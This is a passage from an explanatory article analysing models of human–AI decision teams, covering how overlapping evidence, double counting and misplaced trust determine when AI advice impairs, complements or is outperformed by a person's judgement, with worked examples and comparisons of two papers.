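| Bayes-rational | 1 | 1 | 0.73 | 0.45 | 77.0% |
| Aware, undertrusting | 1 | 0.625 | 0.73 | 0.28 | 76.9% |
| Neglecting | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 76.9% |
| Neglecting, undertrusting | 0 | 0.625 | 1 | 0.625 | 77.0% |
| Neglecting, overtrusting | 0 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 76.3% |

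All five teams beat the person alone (76.0%) and the AI alone (73.6%), so every row is a case of complementarity. Other combinations of capability, overlap and trust lead to impairment or automation.

Completely ignoring a 75% overlap lowers this person's accuracy by only about a tenth of a percentage point, but it inflates their confidence far more. A person who treated the two totals as independent would believe they had evidence worth 1.8, enough to be right 82.9% of the time, when they are actually right 76.9% of the time.

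In the fourth row, the two mistakes cancel exactly. Accuracy depends only on the ratio of the two weights, because multiplying both by the same positive number doesn't change the sign of the sum. The ideal ratio here is 25/40, or 0.625, so a person who ignores overlap entirely but has a trust of 0.625 gives the same answers as the Bayes-rational person. The same undertrust slightly reduces accuracy for someone who already allows for the overlap.

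The Bayes-rational person makes the best possible use of two totals, their own and the AI's, but doesn't capture everything in the evidence. There are 12 different cues, worth 1.2 in all, and someone who counted each once would be right 78.1% of the time. The Bayes-rational person is right a percentage point less often because they can't tell which cues went into both totals. Their best option is to give their own total a weight of 0.73 and the AI's a weight of 0.45, so a cue that went into both gets 1.18. An AI that showed which evidence it had relied on could in principle help a person do better by letting them leave out whatever they had already counted.

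### What the model simplifies

The bell curves are a good approximation when a judgement rests on many small cues, because sums of many independent pieces tend towards a normal distribution. They are less accurate when a few cues dominate, or when a cue is usually uninformative but occasionally decisive, as a laboratory test might be.

Kong and colleagues show that the same formulas hold for cues of unequal strength if overlap means the share of the AI's capability that comes from shared cues. Suppose an AI has three cues, worth 0.6, 0.1 and 0.1, and the person holds only the first. The overlap is again 0.75. One prominent feature of an X-ray could likewise produce a high overlap even if the radiologist and the AI had little else in common.

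The linear rule is a second simplification, and Kong and colleagues call it a substantial one. Under this rule, the person uses the same two weights in every case. They can still overrule the AI when their own evidence is strong, but they can't learn which types of question it answers reliably and weigh its advice accordingly. They also can't accept its answer outright when they are tired and ignore it when they are not. For people who do these things, the two weights are at best an average of their behaviour.

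The model also requires the AI's advice to convey the full strength of its evidence. Kong and colleagues allow the advice to be a recommended answer, a probability or a written explanation, and assume that each conveys ℓ_A exactly. A probability could do so, but a bare "yes" doesn't show whether the AI's odds were 20 to 1 or barely better than even. From the example AI's record, the person could infer only that its answers are right 73.6% of the time, so they would treat every "yes" as evidence of about 2.8 to 1. A vague written explanation also conveys less than ℓ_A, while a detailed one may convey more, since a reader can check the reasoning and sometimes spot a mistake.

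## When does the AI help, when does it hurt, and when is it better alone?

For a person who ignores overlap, two levels of AI capability separate the three outcomes. Below the lower level, the AI's advice makes the person less accurate (impairment). Above the higher level, the AI alone is more accurate than the team (automation). Between them, the team is more accurate than either the person or the AI alone (complementarity). The two levels move closer together as overlap grows. If overlap is low enough, the lower level disappears and even a weak AI helps.

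The person in the earlier example, who has 10 cues, ignores overlap and has a trust of 1, is right 76.0% of the time without help. An AI with 8 cues, 6 of them shared, raised that to 76.9%. An AI with 4 cues, 3 of them shared, would instead lower the person's accuracy from 76.0% to 75.8%. An AI with 13 cues and the same 75% overlap would raise it to 78.5%, but that AI would be right 79.0% of the time alone.

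Kong and colleagues prove the general result for an even prior and an awareness of 0. They add that the same forces apply to people who partly account for the overlap, though these people double count less.

### When advice starts to help

For a person who ignores overlap, the two weights are 1 and β̂, so the team's signal and noise are

$$S = \tau_H + \hat\beta\tau_A \qquad\qquad V = \tau_H + \hat\beta(\hat\beta + 2\lambda)\tau_A$$

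The team's accuracy is Φ(S/√(2V)) and the person's is Φ(√(τ_H/2)). Φ always rises, so the team is more accurate whenever the number inside its brackets is larger. Squaring both numbers and doubling them gives the condition S²/V > τ_H. After multiplying by V, cancelling τ_H² on both sides and dividing by β̂τ_A, this becomes

$$2\tau_H + \hat\beta\tau_A \;>\; (\hat\beta + 2\lambda)\,\tau_H$$

Solving for τ_A gives the augmentation threshold, the capability the AI needs before its advice helps:

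$$\tau_A > \tau_{\text{aug}} = \frac{\hat\beta + 2\lambda - 2}{\hat\beta}\,\tau_H$$

The top of the fraction compares 2 with β̂ + 2λ. When the AI is very weak, the 2 measures how much its advice adds to the squared signal, and β̂ + 2λ measures how much it adds to the noise. For a person with a trust of 1, β̂ + 2λ is 1 without overlap, 2 at 50% overlap and 2.8 at 90% overlap. So above 50% overlap, a very weak AI adds more noise than signal. A stronger AI can still help, because the term β̂τ_A on the left of the condition grows with the AI's capability.

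If β̂ + 2λ is 2 or less, the threshold is zero or negative and advice from any AI helps. Advice can therefore hurt only when the overlap, λ, exceeds 1 − β̂/2.

### When the AI is better alone

The AI's own accuracy is Φ(√(τ_A/2)), so the team beats the AI when S²/V > τ_A. This time the β̂²τ_A² terms cancel. If x stands for τ_A/τ_H, the AI's capability as a multiple of the person's, the condition becomes

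$$1 + (2\hat\beta - 1)\,x - 2\hat\beta\lambda\,x^2 > 0$$

For a very weak AI the first term dominates and the condition holds. If there is any overlap, the last term eventually outgrows the others and the condition fails. It switches only once, at the positive solution of the quadratic equation. Multiplying that solution by τ_H gives the automation threshold:

$$\tau_{\text{auto}} = \frac{2\,\tau_H}{1 - 2\hat\beta + \sqrt{(1 - 2\hat\beta)^2 + 8\hat\beta\lambda}}$$

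Without overlap, the last term vanishes, and a person whose trust is at least one half improves on the AI however capable it is. If trust is below one half, the AI alone outperforms the team once its capability exceeds τ_H/(1 − 2β̂), which is twice the person's capability when trust is 0.25. Strong distrust can therefore make automation the better choice even when the person doesn't double-count any information.

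### How overlap changes the outcome

Kong and colleagues' theorem combines the two thresholds:

- At low overlap (λ up to 1 − β̂/2), the team is the most accurate until the AI reaches τ_auto, and the AI is the most accurate from there on.
- At moderate overlap (λ above 1 − β̂/2 but below 1), there is impairment below τ_aug, complementarity between the thresholds and automation above τ_auto.
- At full overlap (λ = 1), both thresholds equal τ_H. Complementarity shrinks to a single point, at which the person, the AI and the team are all equally accurate.

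An AI that has only cues the person already has can't be more capable than the person. So at full overlap, a weaker AI impairs the person's decisions, and an equally capable one results in the three-way tie.

Whenever overlap is less than full, τ_aug lies below τ_H and τ_auto lies above it, so an AI exactly as capable as the person always improves the person's decisions, even if the person ignores the overlap completely. Setting x = 1 in the quadratic condition confirms this, because the left side becomes 2β̂(1 − λ), which is positive.

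The thresholds are easier to picture as accuracies. For a person who is right 76.0% of the time and has a trust of 1, they are:

| Overlap | Advice harms if the AI's own accuracy is below | AI is better alone if its own accuracy is above |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | never harms | 95.6% |
| 30% | never harms | 86.2% |
| 50% | never harms | 81.6% |
| 70% | 67.3% | 78.8% |
| 90% | 73.6% | 76.8% |

At 30% overlap, the team is the most accurate whenever the AI's accuracy is above chance and below 86.2%. At 90% overlap, the team is the most accurate only when the AI's accuracy is within a range about three percentage points wide.

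### A worked case at 90% overlap

With τ_H = 1, β̂ = 1 and λ = 0.9, the formulas give τ_aug = 0.80 and τ_auto = 1.07. The accuracies for AIs of different capability are:

| AI's capability | Person alone | Team | AI alone | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 76.0% | 75.4% | 58.8% | Impairment |
| 0.29 | 76.0% | 75.1% | 64.8% | Impairment |
| 0.4 | 76.0% | 75.2% | 67.3% | Impairment |
| 0.8 | 76.0% | 76.0% | 73.6% | Person and team tie |
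| 1.0 | 76.0% | 76.6% | 76.0% | Complementarity |
| 1.1 | 76.0% | 76.9% | 77.1% | Automation |

Team accuracy depends heavily on overlap. If the AI in the 0.4 row had an overlap of 30% instead of 90%, it would raise the person's accuracy to 78.0%, even though the AI alone is right only 67.3% of the time. This team would be more accurate than any in the table, including those whose AI is at least as accurate as the person.

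All the gaps between person and team are small, and the harm in this example stays below one percentage point.

### Does a more capable AI do more harm?

One of Kong and colleagues' main claims is that a more capable AI can reduce the accuracy of a person who neglects overlap. Zewe puts this more strongly in MIT's announcement, writing that when neglect and overlap are both high, "performance suffers more if the AI is more capable."

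In the table, team accuracy falls only until the AI's capability reaches about 0.29, then rises with every improvement in the AI. But the person would still do better without the AI's advice until its capability reaches 0.80.

The turning point follows from the formula for accuracy. Differentiating S²/V with respect to τ_A gives an expression with the same sign as

$$(2 - \hat\beta - 2\lambda)\,\tau_H + \hat\beta(\hat\beta + 2\lambda)\,\tau_A$$

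When impairment is possible, the first term is negative. The second grows with the AI's capability, and the two cancel at

$$\tau_A = \frac{\tau_{\text{aug}}}{\hat\beta + 2\lambda}$$

In the example this is 0.80/2.8, or about 0.29. Impairment requires β̂ + 2λ to be more than 2, so the decline always ends before the AI is halfway to the augmentation threshold. It also always ends before the AI has half the person's capability. With a trust of 1, it ends by the time the AI has a third of the person's capability. If the person is right 76.0% of the time, an AI with a third of their capability would be right 65.8% of the time. Improving any AI more accurate than this, without changing the overlap, would make the team more accurate.

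The paper's claim that a more capable AI *can* lower accuracy is therefore right, but the announcement's version is too general, because over most of the range where the AI does harm, a more capable AI does less harm.

Zewe says a more capable AI gives people stronger evidence to reinforce what they already believe, which explains overconfidence well. In the worked case, raising the AI's capability from 0.4 to 1.0 raises the accuracy the person would expect of themselves from 79.9% to 84.1%. Their actual accuracy rises only from 75.2% to 76.6%, so their overconfidence grows from 4.7 points to 7.5.

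All of this holds overlap fixed, but a new AI may overlap more or less with the person than the old one did. Suppose an organisation's current AI has a capability of 0.4 and 30% overlap, and its replacement has a capability of 1.0 and 90% overlap. The new AI is right 76.0% of the time instead of 67.3%, but the team's accuracy drops from 78.0% to 76.6%. The extra overlap causes this loss, since at 30% overlap the more capable AI would have raised the team's accuracy to 81.0%.

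### Why the AI eventually overtakes the team

If the overlap stays fixed above zero while the AI improves, the AI eventually becomes more accurate than a team whose human member ignores overlap. At the limit on capability from the previous section, τ_A = τ_H/λ, the AI has every cue the person has, so the person has nothing to add. But a person who ignores overlap still gives their own total a weight of 1, which counts those cues twice and makes the team's answer less accurate than the AI's.

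Since accuracy changes smoothly with capability, the AI alone must become more accurate than the team before it reaches that limit. At 90% overlap, this happens at 1.07, just below the limit of 1.11. At 30% overlap, it happens at 2.37, and the limit is 3.33.

The AI can match a Bayes-rational person but never outperform them, because such a person gives their own total less weight as the AI gains more of their cues. Kong and colleagues conclude that inevitable automation reflects how the person uses the evidence, not the evidence itself.

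They call automation "inevitable as AI capability grows", but this depends on the AI continuing to pick up the person's cues as it improves. Some cues may stay out of its reach, such as what a doctor learns by examining a patient. The number of shared cues then stops growing, and the overlap, which is a share of the AI's cues, falls as the AI gains others. Under the quadratic condition, if a person with a trust of 1 holds more than half of their evidence in cues that the AI can never get, the team stays ahead of the AI at any capability, even though the person ignores the overlap.

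### More trust raises both thresholds

Kong and colleagues also prove that, at any overlap between 0 and 1, a person with more trust in the AI has a higher augmentation threshold and a higher automation threshold. For the augmentation threshold, this is easy to see if we rewrite the formula as

$$\tau_{\text{aug}} = \left(1 - \frac{2(1 - \lambda)}{\hat\beta}\right)\tau_H$$

Greater trust makes the fraction smaller, so the threshold rises towards τ_H.

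Extreme cases show why both thresholds rise with trust. A person with very high trust practically copies the AI, so advice helps them only if the AI is at least about as good as they are. That person also performs only slightly worse than the AI, so the automation threshold approaches its upper limit of τ_H/λ. A person with almost no trust practically ignores the AI, so its advice can hardly harm them, but the AI is better alone almost as soon as it is more capable than they are.

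Kong and colleagues work out the thresholds for three levels of trust, with τ_H = 1:

| Trust | Impairment possible above an overlap of | Augmentation threshold at 90% overlap | Automation threshold at 50% overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 75% | 0.60 | 1.41 |
| 1 | 50% | 0.80 | 1.62 |
| 1.5 | 25% | 0.87 | 1.72 |

With advice from an AI that has a capability of 0.7 and 90% overlap, a person with a trust of 1 is right 75.8% of the time, slightly less than the 76.0% they would manage alone. Lowering their trust to 0.5 raises their accuracy with the AI to 76.1%, a very small gain over working alone.

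The same wariness hurts when the AI is strong and brings more new evidence. With a capability of 1.5 and 50% overlap, the AI alone is right 80.7% of the time. With its advice, a person with a trust of 1 is right 81.2% of the time, but a person with a trust of 0.5 is right 80.2% of the time, which is worse than the AI alone.

Overtrust can also do harm when there is no overlap (λ = 0), because the augmentation threshold is still positive once trust exceeds 2. For example, a person with a trust of 4 loses accuracy whenever the AI has less than half their capability, even though everything it contributes is new. They give its weak evidence too much weight relative to their own.

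### When one answer is more common than the other

Overconfidence affects accuracy only when the prior is uneven. If a disease is rare, the evidence for it has to outweigh its rarity, and someone who has counted part of the evidence twice will too often conclude that it does.

Kong and colleagues prove that, for a person who ignores overlap, if the team is no more accurate than the person alone at a 50% prior, it is no more accurate at any other prior. The same is true when the team is compared with the AI alone. Uneven priors can also create cases of impairment and automation that don't occur with an even prior. If the prior isn't too far from even, there are still two thresholds, but they meet before the overlap reaches 100%.

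The AI with 8 cues and 75% overlap is one of the cases that change. With an even prior, its advice raises the person's accuracy from 76.0% to 76.9%. If "yes" is the right answer in only one case in four and nothing else changes, its advice lowers the person's accuracy from 81.6% to 81.4%. Medical screening usually involves priors far more uneven than this, so the thresholds for an even prior are likely to make AI advice look safer there than it is.

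### What if people learn?

The thresholds describe the effect of changing the AI while the person stays the same. In the worked case, the person's trust in the AI is 1 whether it is right 59% or 77% of the time.

If trust changed with the AI, the outcome could be very different. For a person who ignores overlap, the level of trust that gives the highest accuracy is

$$\hat\beta^{*} = \frac{\tau_H(1 - \lambda)}{\tau_H - \lambda\tau_A}$$

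At 90% overlap, this is 0.16 for an AI with a capability of 0.4, 1 for a capability of 1.0, and 10 for a capability of 1.1. A person who learned to make these adjustments would give the same answers as the Bayes-rational person, even without noticing the overlap. Impairment and automation would both disappear. The three regions therefore exist only to the extent that people fail to learn how much to trust each AI.

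Whether people do learn seems to depend mainly on feedback. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), Jones, Wong and colleagues had students answer 30 questions, mainly on physics, probability and logic, and then discuss five of them with GPT-4.5, an OpenAI chatbot. The researchers told the chatbot which answer to argue for. In the first four discussions, it argued for the right answer every time, half the time or never, depending on the group. In the fifth, it always disagreed with the student's original answer.

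In the first experiment, 123 students learned the right answer after each conversation with a chatbot. On the fifth question, 95% of students adopted the chatbot's answer if it had always been right, 80% if it had been right half the time, and 61% if it had always been wrong. When the researchers repeated the experiment without feedback, the chatbot's record made no significant difference. Overall, Jones and colleagues report that people with feedback followed helpful chatbots 67% of the time and unhelpful ones 21% of the time. Without feedback, people followed helpful chatbots 38% of the time and unhelpful ones 48% of the time.

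It is therefore reasonable to assume that trust stays fixed when people rarely find out whether the AI was right, but not when they find out immediately. Even with immediate feedback, though, the students adjusted their trust only partly, since most still followed a chatbot that had just been wrong four times in a row.

They also had an unusually easy distinction to learn, because the chatbots were always right, right half the time or never right. At 90% overlap, the thresholds correspond to AIs that are right 73.6% and 76.8% of the time. A person counting right and wrong answers would need feedback on more than 700 cases before the difference between these two exceeded two standard errors. Someone in a job with good feedback might learn to ignore a useless AI within a day, but take months to find out that a fairly good one was slightly lowering their accuracy.

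Few experiments have looked at this kind of learning. Only three of the ten studies with feedback in Berger and colleagues' reanalysis tracked how people's use of the AI changed from case to case. They also cite a separate review of 124 studies of human–AI decisions, six of which gave feedback. *The Belief Update Gate* (2026) argues that researchers should treat reliance as something that changes while people watch an AI succeed and fail. Kong and colleagues found that workers responded similarly to a strong chatbot and a weaker one, but each worker used only one, so nobody could compare them.

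People may also change in ways that make the team worse. *The Scaling Paradox in Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) examines how much effort workers choose to put in when they misjudge an AI's capability, and whether a better AI then leads to better results. It cites work by Lu and Tomlin in which managers who receive an AI's forecasts may put less effort into their own. The MIT model leaves out such changes because it holds the person's capability fixed.

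If a person gathers fewer cues because they rely on a better AI, the loss could cancel the AI's improvement. At 30% overlap, replacing an AI that has 4 cues with one that has 10 would raise the team's accuracy from 78.0% to 81.0% if the person kept gathering all 10 of their own cues. If the person relied on the better AI and gathered only 3 cues, one of which the AI also had, the team's accuracy would be 77.4%, slightly lower than with the weaker AI.

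## How large can the harm be, and can the team do worse than both?

When both answers are equally common, a person who ignores overlap but takes the AI's reports at face value can lose at most 1.4 percentage points of accuracy by seeing its advice. A bigger loss requires overtrust, one answer being more common than the other, or something outside the model. MIT's announcement says that a team with high overlap does worse than either partner alone. This can happen when one answer is more common or when the person has to estimate a quantity, but when both answers are equally common, the team is at least as accurate as the less accurate partner.

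### The largest possible loss

Kong and colleagues don't give a largest possible loss, but their accuracy formula implies one. Accuracy is Φ of a signal-to-noise ratio r, which is √(τ_H/2) for the person alone and S/√(2V) for the team. For a person who ignores overlap, if x again stands for the AI's capability as a multiple of the person's, then

$$\left(\frac{r_{\text{team}}}{r_{\text{person}}}\right)^2 = \frac{(1 + \hat\beta x)^2}{1 + \hat\beta(\hat\beta + 2\lambda)\,x}$$

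The right-hand side is smallest at the turning point from the previous section, where more capability stops lowering the team's accuracy. Writing c for β̂ + 2λ, and assuming c is above 2 so that harm is possible, the lowest value of the ratio is

$$\frac{r_{\text{team}}}{r_{\text{person}}} = \frac{2\sqrt{c - 1}}{c}$$

The lowest the team's ratio can fall, as a fraction of the person's, decreases as c rises, so full overlap is the worst case. With full overlap, c is 2 + β̂, and the team's ratio can fall to 2√(1 + β̂)/(2 + β̂) of the person's. This happens when the AI has 1/(2 + β̂) of the person's capability.

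With a trust of 1, the lowest value is 0.94, a drop of about 6% in the signal-to-noise ratio. The cost in accuracy depends on how good the person is. Someone close to guessing has little to lose, and someone who is almost always right has a wide margin. The loss is largest for people who are right about 85% of the time on their own:

| Trust | Lowest r as a share of the person's | AI alone | Person alone | Team | Largest loss (points) |
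|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.98 | 73.9% | 84.4% | 83.9% | 0.5 |
| 1 | 0.94 | 72.4% | 84.8% | 83.4% | 1.4 |
| 2 | 0.87 | 70.4% | 85.8% | 82.4% | 3.5 |
| 5 | 0.70 | 67.3% | 88.2% | 79.6% | 8.5 |

(Each figure is rounded separately, here and in the tables below.)

Overlap can add at most 2 to c, but trust can add any amount. A person who double counts evidence but doesn't overtrust the AI therefore never loses more than 1.4 points. With a trust of 2, the person loses nothing if the AI's evidence is all new and up to 3.5 points if none of it is. With a trust of 5, the person can lose up to 5.4 points even with no overlap.

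A trust of 5 is extreme, though, because a person with that much trust would treat an AI's report of 70% as 98.6%. Kong and colleagues estimate a much lower trust, about 0.285, from data on real workers, and at that level the largest possible loss is 0.2 points.

These limits also hold for people who account for part of the overlap. When the AI is weaker than the person, someone who is partly aware of the overlap gives the AI's evidence less weight relative to their own. Their behavior then falls between ignoring the AI, which does no harm, and neglecting the overlap completely.

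### Why the team can't come last when the prior is even

Under Kong and colleagues' formula, the team cannot be less accurate than both the human and the AI when the prior is even. In this case, the formula contradicts Zewe's statement that when neglect and overlap are both high, "the team will perform worse than either would on their own."

The person's decision rests on the sum of two weighted totals. Let s_H be the standard deviation of the person's weighted total, w_H√(2τ_H), and s_A that of the AI's. The person's part of the signal is w_Hτ_H, which equals s_H times the person's own signal-to-noise ratio. The same is true of the AI's part. The standard deviation of a sum is never more than the two standard deviations added together, however closely the errors move together. So

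$$r_{\text{team}} \;\ge\; \frac{s_H\, r_{\text{person}} + s_A\, r_{\text{AI}}}{s_H + s_A}$$

The right-hand side is a weighted average of the two individual ratios, so it can't be lower than both. The team is therefore at least as accurate as the less accurate partner. This holds as long as the weights aren't negative, which is true for everyone in the model, whatever their awareness and trust. The team can tie with the less accurate partner only if the person and the AI have exactly the same cues.

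In the worked case from the previous section, with 90% overlap and an AI capability of 0.4, the person alone was right 76.0% of the time and the AI alone 67.3%. The weighted average sets a lower bound of 72.8% on the team's accuracy, and the team was right 75.2% of the time. The advice made the person slightly less accurate, but the team was still much more accurate than the AI.

The announcement may have misreported "or" as "and". In their February paper, Amin and colleagues write that at high overlap the assisted person is always "dominated by the human-alone or the AI-alone", which is a much weaker claim than doing worse than both. Vaccaro and colleagues use similarly loose wording in *AutoAnalysis*. They write that teams "underperformed either humans or AI working alone", but they compared teams with the better of the two.

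Real teams sometimes do worse than either the person or the AI alone, as people with chatbots did in the medical experiment by Bean and colleagues. If 34.5% of them named a relevant condition, and people without chatbots had 1.76 times their odds of doing so, then about 48% of people without chatbots succeeded, a gap of some 13 points. Information lost in the conversations explains a gap of that size better than double counting does.

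### The bell curves matter

The guarantee depends on how the model describes evidence. In *A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration*, Peng, Garg and Kleinberg (2024) proved that no such guarantee exists in general. When partners each give calibrated probabilities, any fixed rule for turning those probabilities into a yes-or-no answer does worse than the least accurate partner in some situations, unless the rule in effect always follows the same partner. The rule can safely switch to another partner only when that partner is completely certain, because a calibrated partner who is certain is always right.

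A small example shows how this can happen. Suppose a person and an AI judge 70 cases, half of them "yes" and half "no", and the person adds up the two log-likelihood ratios as if they were independent:

| Cases | Person right | AI right | Team right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50: both 90% sure of the same answer | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| 10: person 90% sure, AI 60% sure of the opposite | 4 | 6 | 4 |
| 10: AI 90% sure, person 60% sure of the opposite | 6 | 4 | 4 |
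| All 70 | 60 | 60 | 58 |

Both partners are calibrated. Each is 90% sure in 60 cases and right in 54 of them, and 60% sure in 10 cases and right in 6. But whenever they disagree, the sum gives the more confident partner's answer, which is usually wrong in those cases, so the team gets fewer answers right than either partner alone.

The bell curves in Kong and colleagues' model rule out this pattern, because they imply that when two equally capable partners disagree, the more confident one is more likely to be right. That is plausible for judgements that rest on many small cues, but less so if, say, an AI gives confident wrong answers in just those unusual cases where a doctor hesitates. Peng and colleagues conclude that knowing how reliable each partner is alone isn't enough for a good rule, which needs either independent judgements or data on how the two partners' answers and the truth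 are related.

### When one answer is much more common

Even with bell curves, the team can do worse than both the human and the AI alone if the prior is uneven, because the sum then includes the prior as well as the two weighted totals.

Suppose a disease affects 10% of patients, and a doctor and an AI, each with a capability of 1, hold exactly the same evidence. The doctor ignores the overlap and has a trust of 1. Among 1,000 patients, the results would be:

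| | Cases found (of 100) | False alarms (of 900) | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctor alone or AI alone | 20 | 11 | 90.9% |
| Team | 47 | 62 | 88.5% |
| Always answering "no disease" | 0 | 0 | 90.0% |

The team is less accurate than either partner, and less accurate than someone who never looks at the patient.

The prior odds against the disease are 9 to 1, so a diagnosis should require evidence stronger than 9 to 1. A doctor who counts the same evidence twice reaches that threshold with evidence of only 3 to 1, because 3 × 3 is 9. Double counting therefore has the same effect as believing that the disease affects one patient in four.

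With an even prior, this mistake would be harmless, because doubling a sum doesn't change its sign. To prove their results for uneven priors, Kong and colleagues show that, among decision rules with the same signal-to-noise ratio, the one with the correct stated confidence is the most accurate.

The team can be less accurate than both the doctor and the AI even when their overlap is only partial. If the two are equally capable and the other numbers stay the same, this happens whenever the overlap is above about 47%. Wariness reduces the harm but doesn't remove it. With full overlap and a trust of 0.5, the team is right 90.1% of the time, compared with 90.9% for either alone.

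Accuracy gives a missed case and a false alarm equal weight. In this example the team finds 27 more cases and raises 51 more false alarms, a trade many doctors would accept. But a doctor who wants that trade can make it alone, by deliberately acting on weaker evidence. With the AI's advice, the doctor makes it by accident, believing the evidence is stronger than it is.

For rarer conditions, the misjudgement can be very large. Amin and colleagues describe a disease that affects one person in a thousand. The doctor and the AI each flag 70% of the people who have it and 1% of those who don't. One flag raises the probability of disease to only 6.5%, too low to justify treatment, but two independent flags raise it to 83.1%. They use the example to show that evidence with almost no value on its own can become valuable in combination.

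With the same numbers, overlap can make the team do worse than either the doctor or the AI alone. If both flag exactly the same people for the same reason, the probability of disease after two flags is still 6.5%, but a doctor who ignores the overlap believes it is 83.1%. Alone, neither would ever diagnose the disease, so each would make 100 errors per 100,000 people, all missed cases. The team would make 1,029 errors, nearly all false diagnoses of healthy people.

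### Estimating a quantity: the February paper

The first version of Amin and colleagues' theory is about estimating a number, such as the price of a house. They measure performance by squared error, which is the squared difference between the estimate and the true value, averaged over many cases.

The person starts with a prior, such as the typical price of houses in the area. The person's own inspection suggests one figure and the AI suggests another. Each source has a precision, which is 1 divided by the variance of its errors. The prior's precision is τ₀, and τ_H and τ_A are the precisions of the person's figure and the AI's. The best estimate from independent sources is their average, weighted by precision, and a person who neglects overlap treats all three as independent. The expected squared errors are then

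$$\text{person alone: } \frac{1}{\tau_0 + \tau_H} \qquad \text{AI alone: } \frac{1}{\tau_0 + \tau_A} \qquad \text{team: } \frac{1}{T} + \frac{2\lambda\tau_A}{T^2}$$

where T is τ₀ + τ_H + τ_A. The first term of the team's error is the error the person expects to make. The second is the extra error due to overlap.

Suppose houses in an area cost $500,000 on average, with a standard deviation of $100,000. An estate agent's inspection of one house suggests $700,000, and such inspections have a typical error of $100,000. In units of $100,000, both precisions are 1, so the best estimate is halfway between the two figures, at $600,000. Its expected squared error is 0.50, which corresponds to a typical error of about $71,000.

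Now an AI with the same evidence also suggests $700,000. An agent who treats this as independent confirmation averages $500,000, $700,000 and $700,000 to get $633,000. The expected squared error rises to 0.56, a typical error of about $75,000, although the agent believes the typical error has fallen to $58,000. The agent alone and the AI alone would each have an expected squared error of 0.50, so the team does worse than both. As in the rare disease example, the agent counts the same evidence twice and gives the prior too little weight.

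With full neglect and no overtrust, the team's squared error is at most 9/8 of the person's, an increase of 12.5%. This limit is the 1.4-point limit in another form, because 9/8 is 1 divided by the square of 0.943, the lowest signal-to-noise ratio for a trust of 1.

### New information minus misuse

Amin and colleagues' first theorem splits the effect of the AI's advice into two parts:

$$\text{error of person alone} - \text{error of team} \;=\; \text{value of new information} - \text{cost of misuse}$$

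The value of new information is how much the advice would reduce a Bayes-rational person's error. The cost of misuse is the average squared distance between that person's estimate and the real person's.

The equation holds because the best estimate already uses everything the person and the AI know. Its remaining error is therefore unrelated to that evidence, and so to the gap between the person's actual estimate and the best one. As with the two shorter sides of a right triangle, the squares add, so the person's squared error is the best possible squared error plus the square of that gap, which is the error added by misuse.

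If the prior, the person and the AI all have a precision of 1, the two parts are:

| Overlap | Value of new information | Cost of misuse | Reduction in error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.167 | 0 | 0.167 |
| 50% | 0.071 | 0.016 | 0.056 |
| 75% | 0.033 | 0.033 | 0 |
| 100% | 0 | 0.056 | −0.056 |

More overlap hurts in two ways, because the AI has less to add and the person misuses more of what it says. The theorem applies to any way of misusing advice, not just correlation neglect, and it doesn't depend on the bell curves. It does require the measure of error to be a Bregman loss, a family that includes squared error. The theorem alone can't predict whether advice will help, so Amin and colleagues use the model of cues and overlap to put numbers on the two parts.

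### Three patterns of overlap

Amin and colleagues find three possible patterns in who performs best as the AI's precision rises and the overlap stays fixed. The first two match the November paper. Below 50% overlap, the team performs best at first, and then the AI does. At intermediate overlap, the person performs best at first, then the team, and then the AI.

In the third pattern, which occurs at high overlap, the team is never the most accurate option. The person alone is the most accurate until the AI becomes as precise as the person, and the AI alone is the most accurate from then on.

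The boundary between intermediate and high overlap is

$$\bar\lambda = \frac{1}{2} + \frac{\tau_H}{2(\tau_0 + \tau_H)}$$

The boundary is at 75% if the prior is as precise as the person's own evidence, and falls to 62.5% if the prior is three times as precise. The more people can learn from the prior alone, the less overlap it takes to rule out complementarity.

Even in the third pattern, the team does worse than both partners only when they are close in ability. With 90% overlap and a prior as precise as the person, the AI must have at least 0.86 times the person's precision, and at that overlap it can have at most 1.11 times. A less precise AI still makes the person's estimates worse, but the team beats the AI. The announcement's claim therefore holds for only part of the range, even though this setting is the most favourable to it.

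### How the two papers fit together

| | February paper | November paper |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Estimate a quantity | Answer yes or no |
| Main measure | Squared error | Accuracy |
| Person's mistakes | Full correlation neglect | Full or partial neglect, and misplaced trust |
| Prior in the main analysis | Informative | Even |
| Can the team do worse than both? | Yes, at high overlap | Not with an even prior, but yes with an uneven one |
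| Data on real decisions | None | ChatBench |

The two models have identical thresholds for impairment and automation when the prior in the February paper contains no information (τ₀ = 0). The team's squared error is then exactly V/S², calculated with a trust of 1. In the November paper, accuracy rises with S²/V, so any change that lowers the error in one model raises accuracy in the other. The boundary for high overlap also moves to 100%, so the third pattern disappears.

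The February paper's third pattern therefore results from the prior. It reappears in the November paper under moderately uneven priors, where the two thresholds meet before the overlap reaches 100%.

The theorem about new information and misuse applies to log loss, a measure that Kong and colleagues discuss in an appendix, but not to accuracy, which isn't a Bregman loss. Someone can misjudge a probability badly and still give the right answer, so misuse may not reduce accuracy at all. Log loss is the negative logarithm of the probability a person gives to the right answer, so lower is better. Someone who always says 50% scores 0.69, a person who is 60% sure of a wrong answer scores 0.92, and one who is 99% sure of it scores 4.61.

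Measured by log loss, the team can do worse than both the person and the AI, even when the prior is 50–50. If the two hold the same evidence and each has a capability of 1, either alone has an average log loss of 0.49. If the person counts that evidence twice, the team's loss rises to 0.57, although accuracy stays at 76.0%. The person gives the same answers as before, but with too much confidence. This matters if someone else acts on the stated probability, as when a surgeon uses a radiologist's report to decide whether to operate.

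## Do people count shared evidence twice and misjudge how far to trust AI?

In laboratory experiments, most people count shared evidence twice, though many stop once someone draws their attention to the overlap. The evidence on trust is more mixed. Professional radiologists gave an AI much less weight than their own judgement, while people without medical training accepted an AI's wrong diagnoses of skin diseases. The radiology experiment is the closest test of the MIT model's assumptions, because it checked the same people for both mistakes.

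### A laboratory test of double counting

Enke and Zimmermann (2019), in *Correlation Neglect in Belief Formation*, asked people to estimate how many items an imaginary container held. Four computers, A to D, each produced an estimate that was right on average but contained random error. Participants saw A's estimate directly, along with reports from three intermediaries, each of which had averaged A's estimate with that of one other computer. The instructions explained this setup with a diagram, and participants had to answer questions about it before they started.

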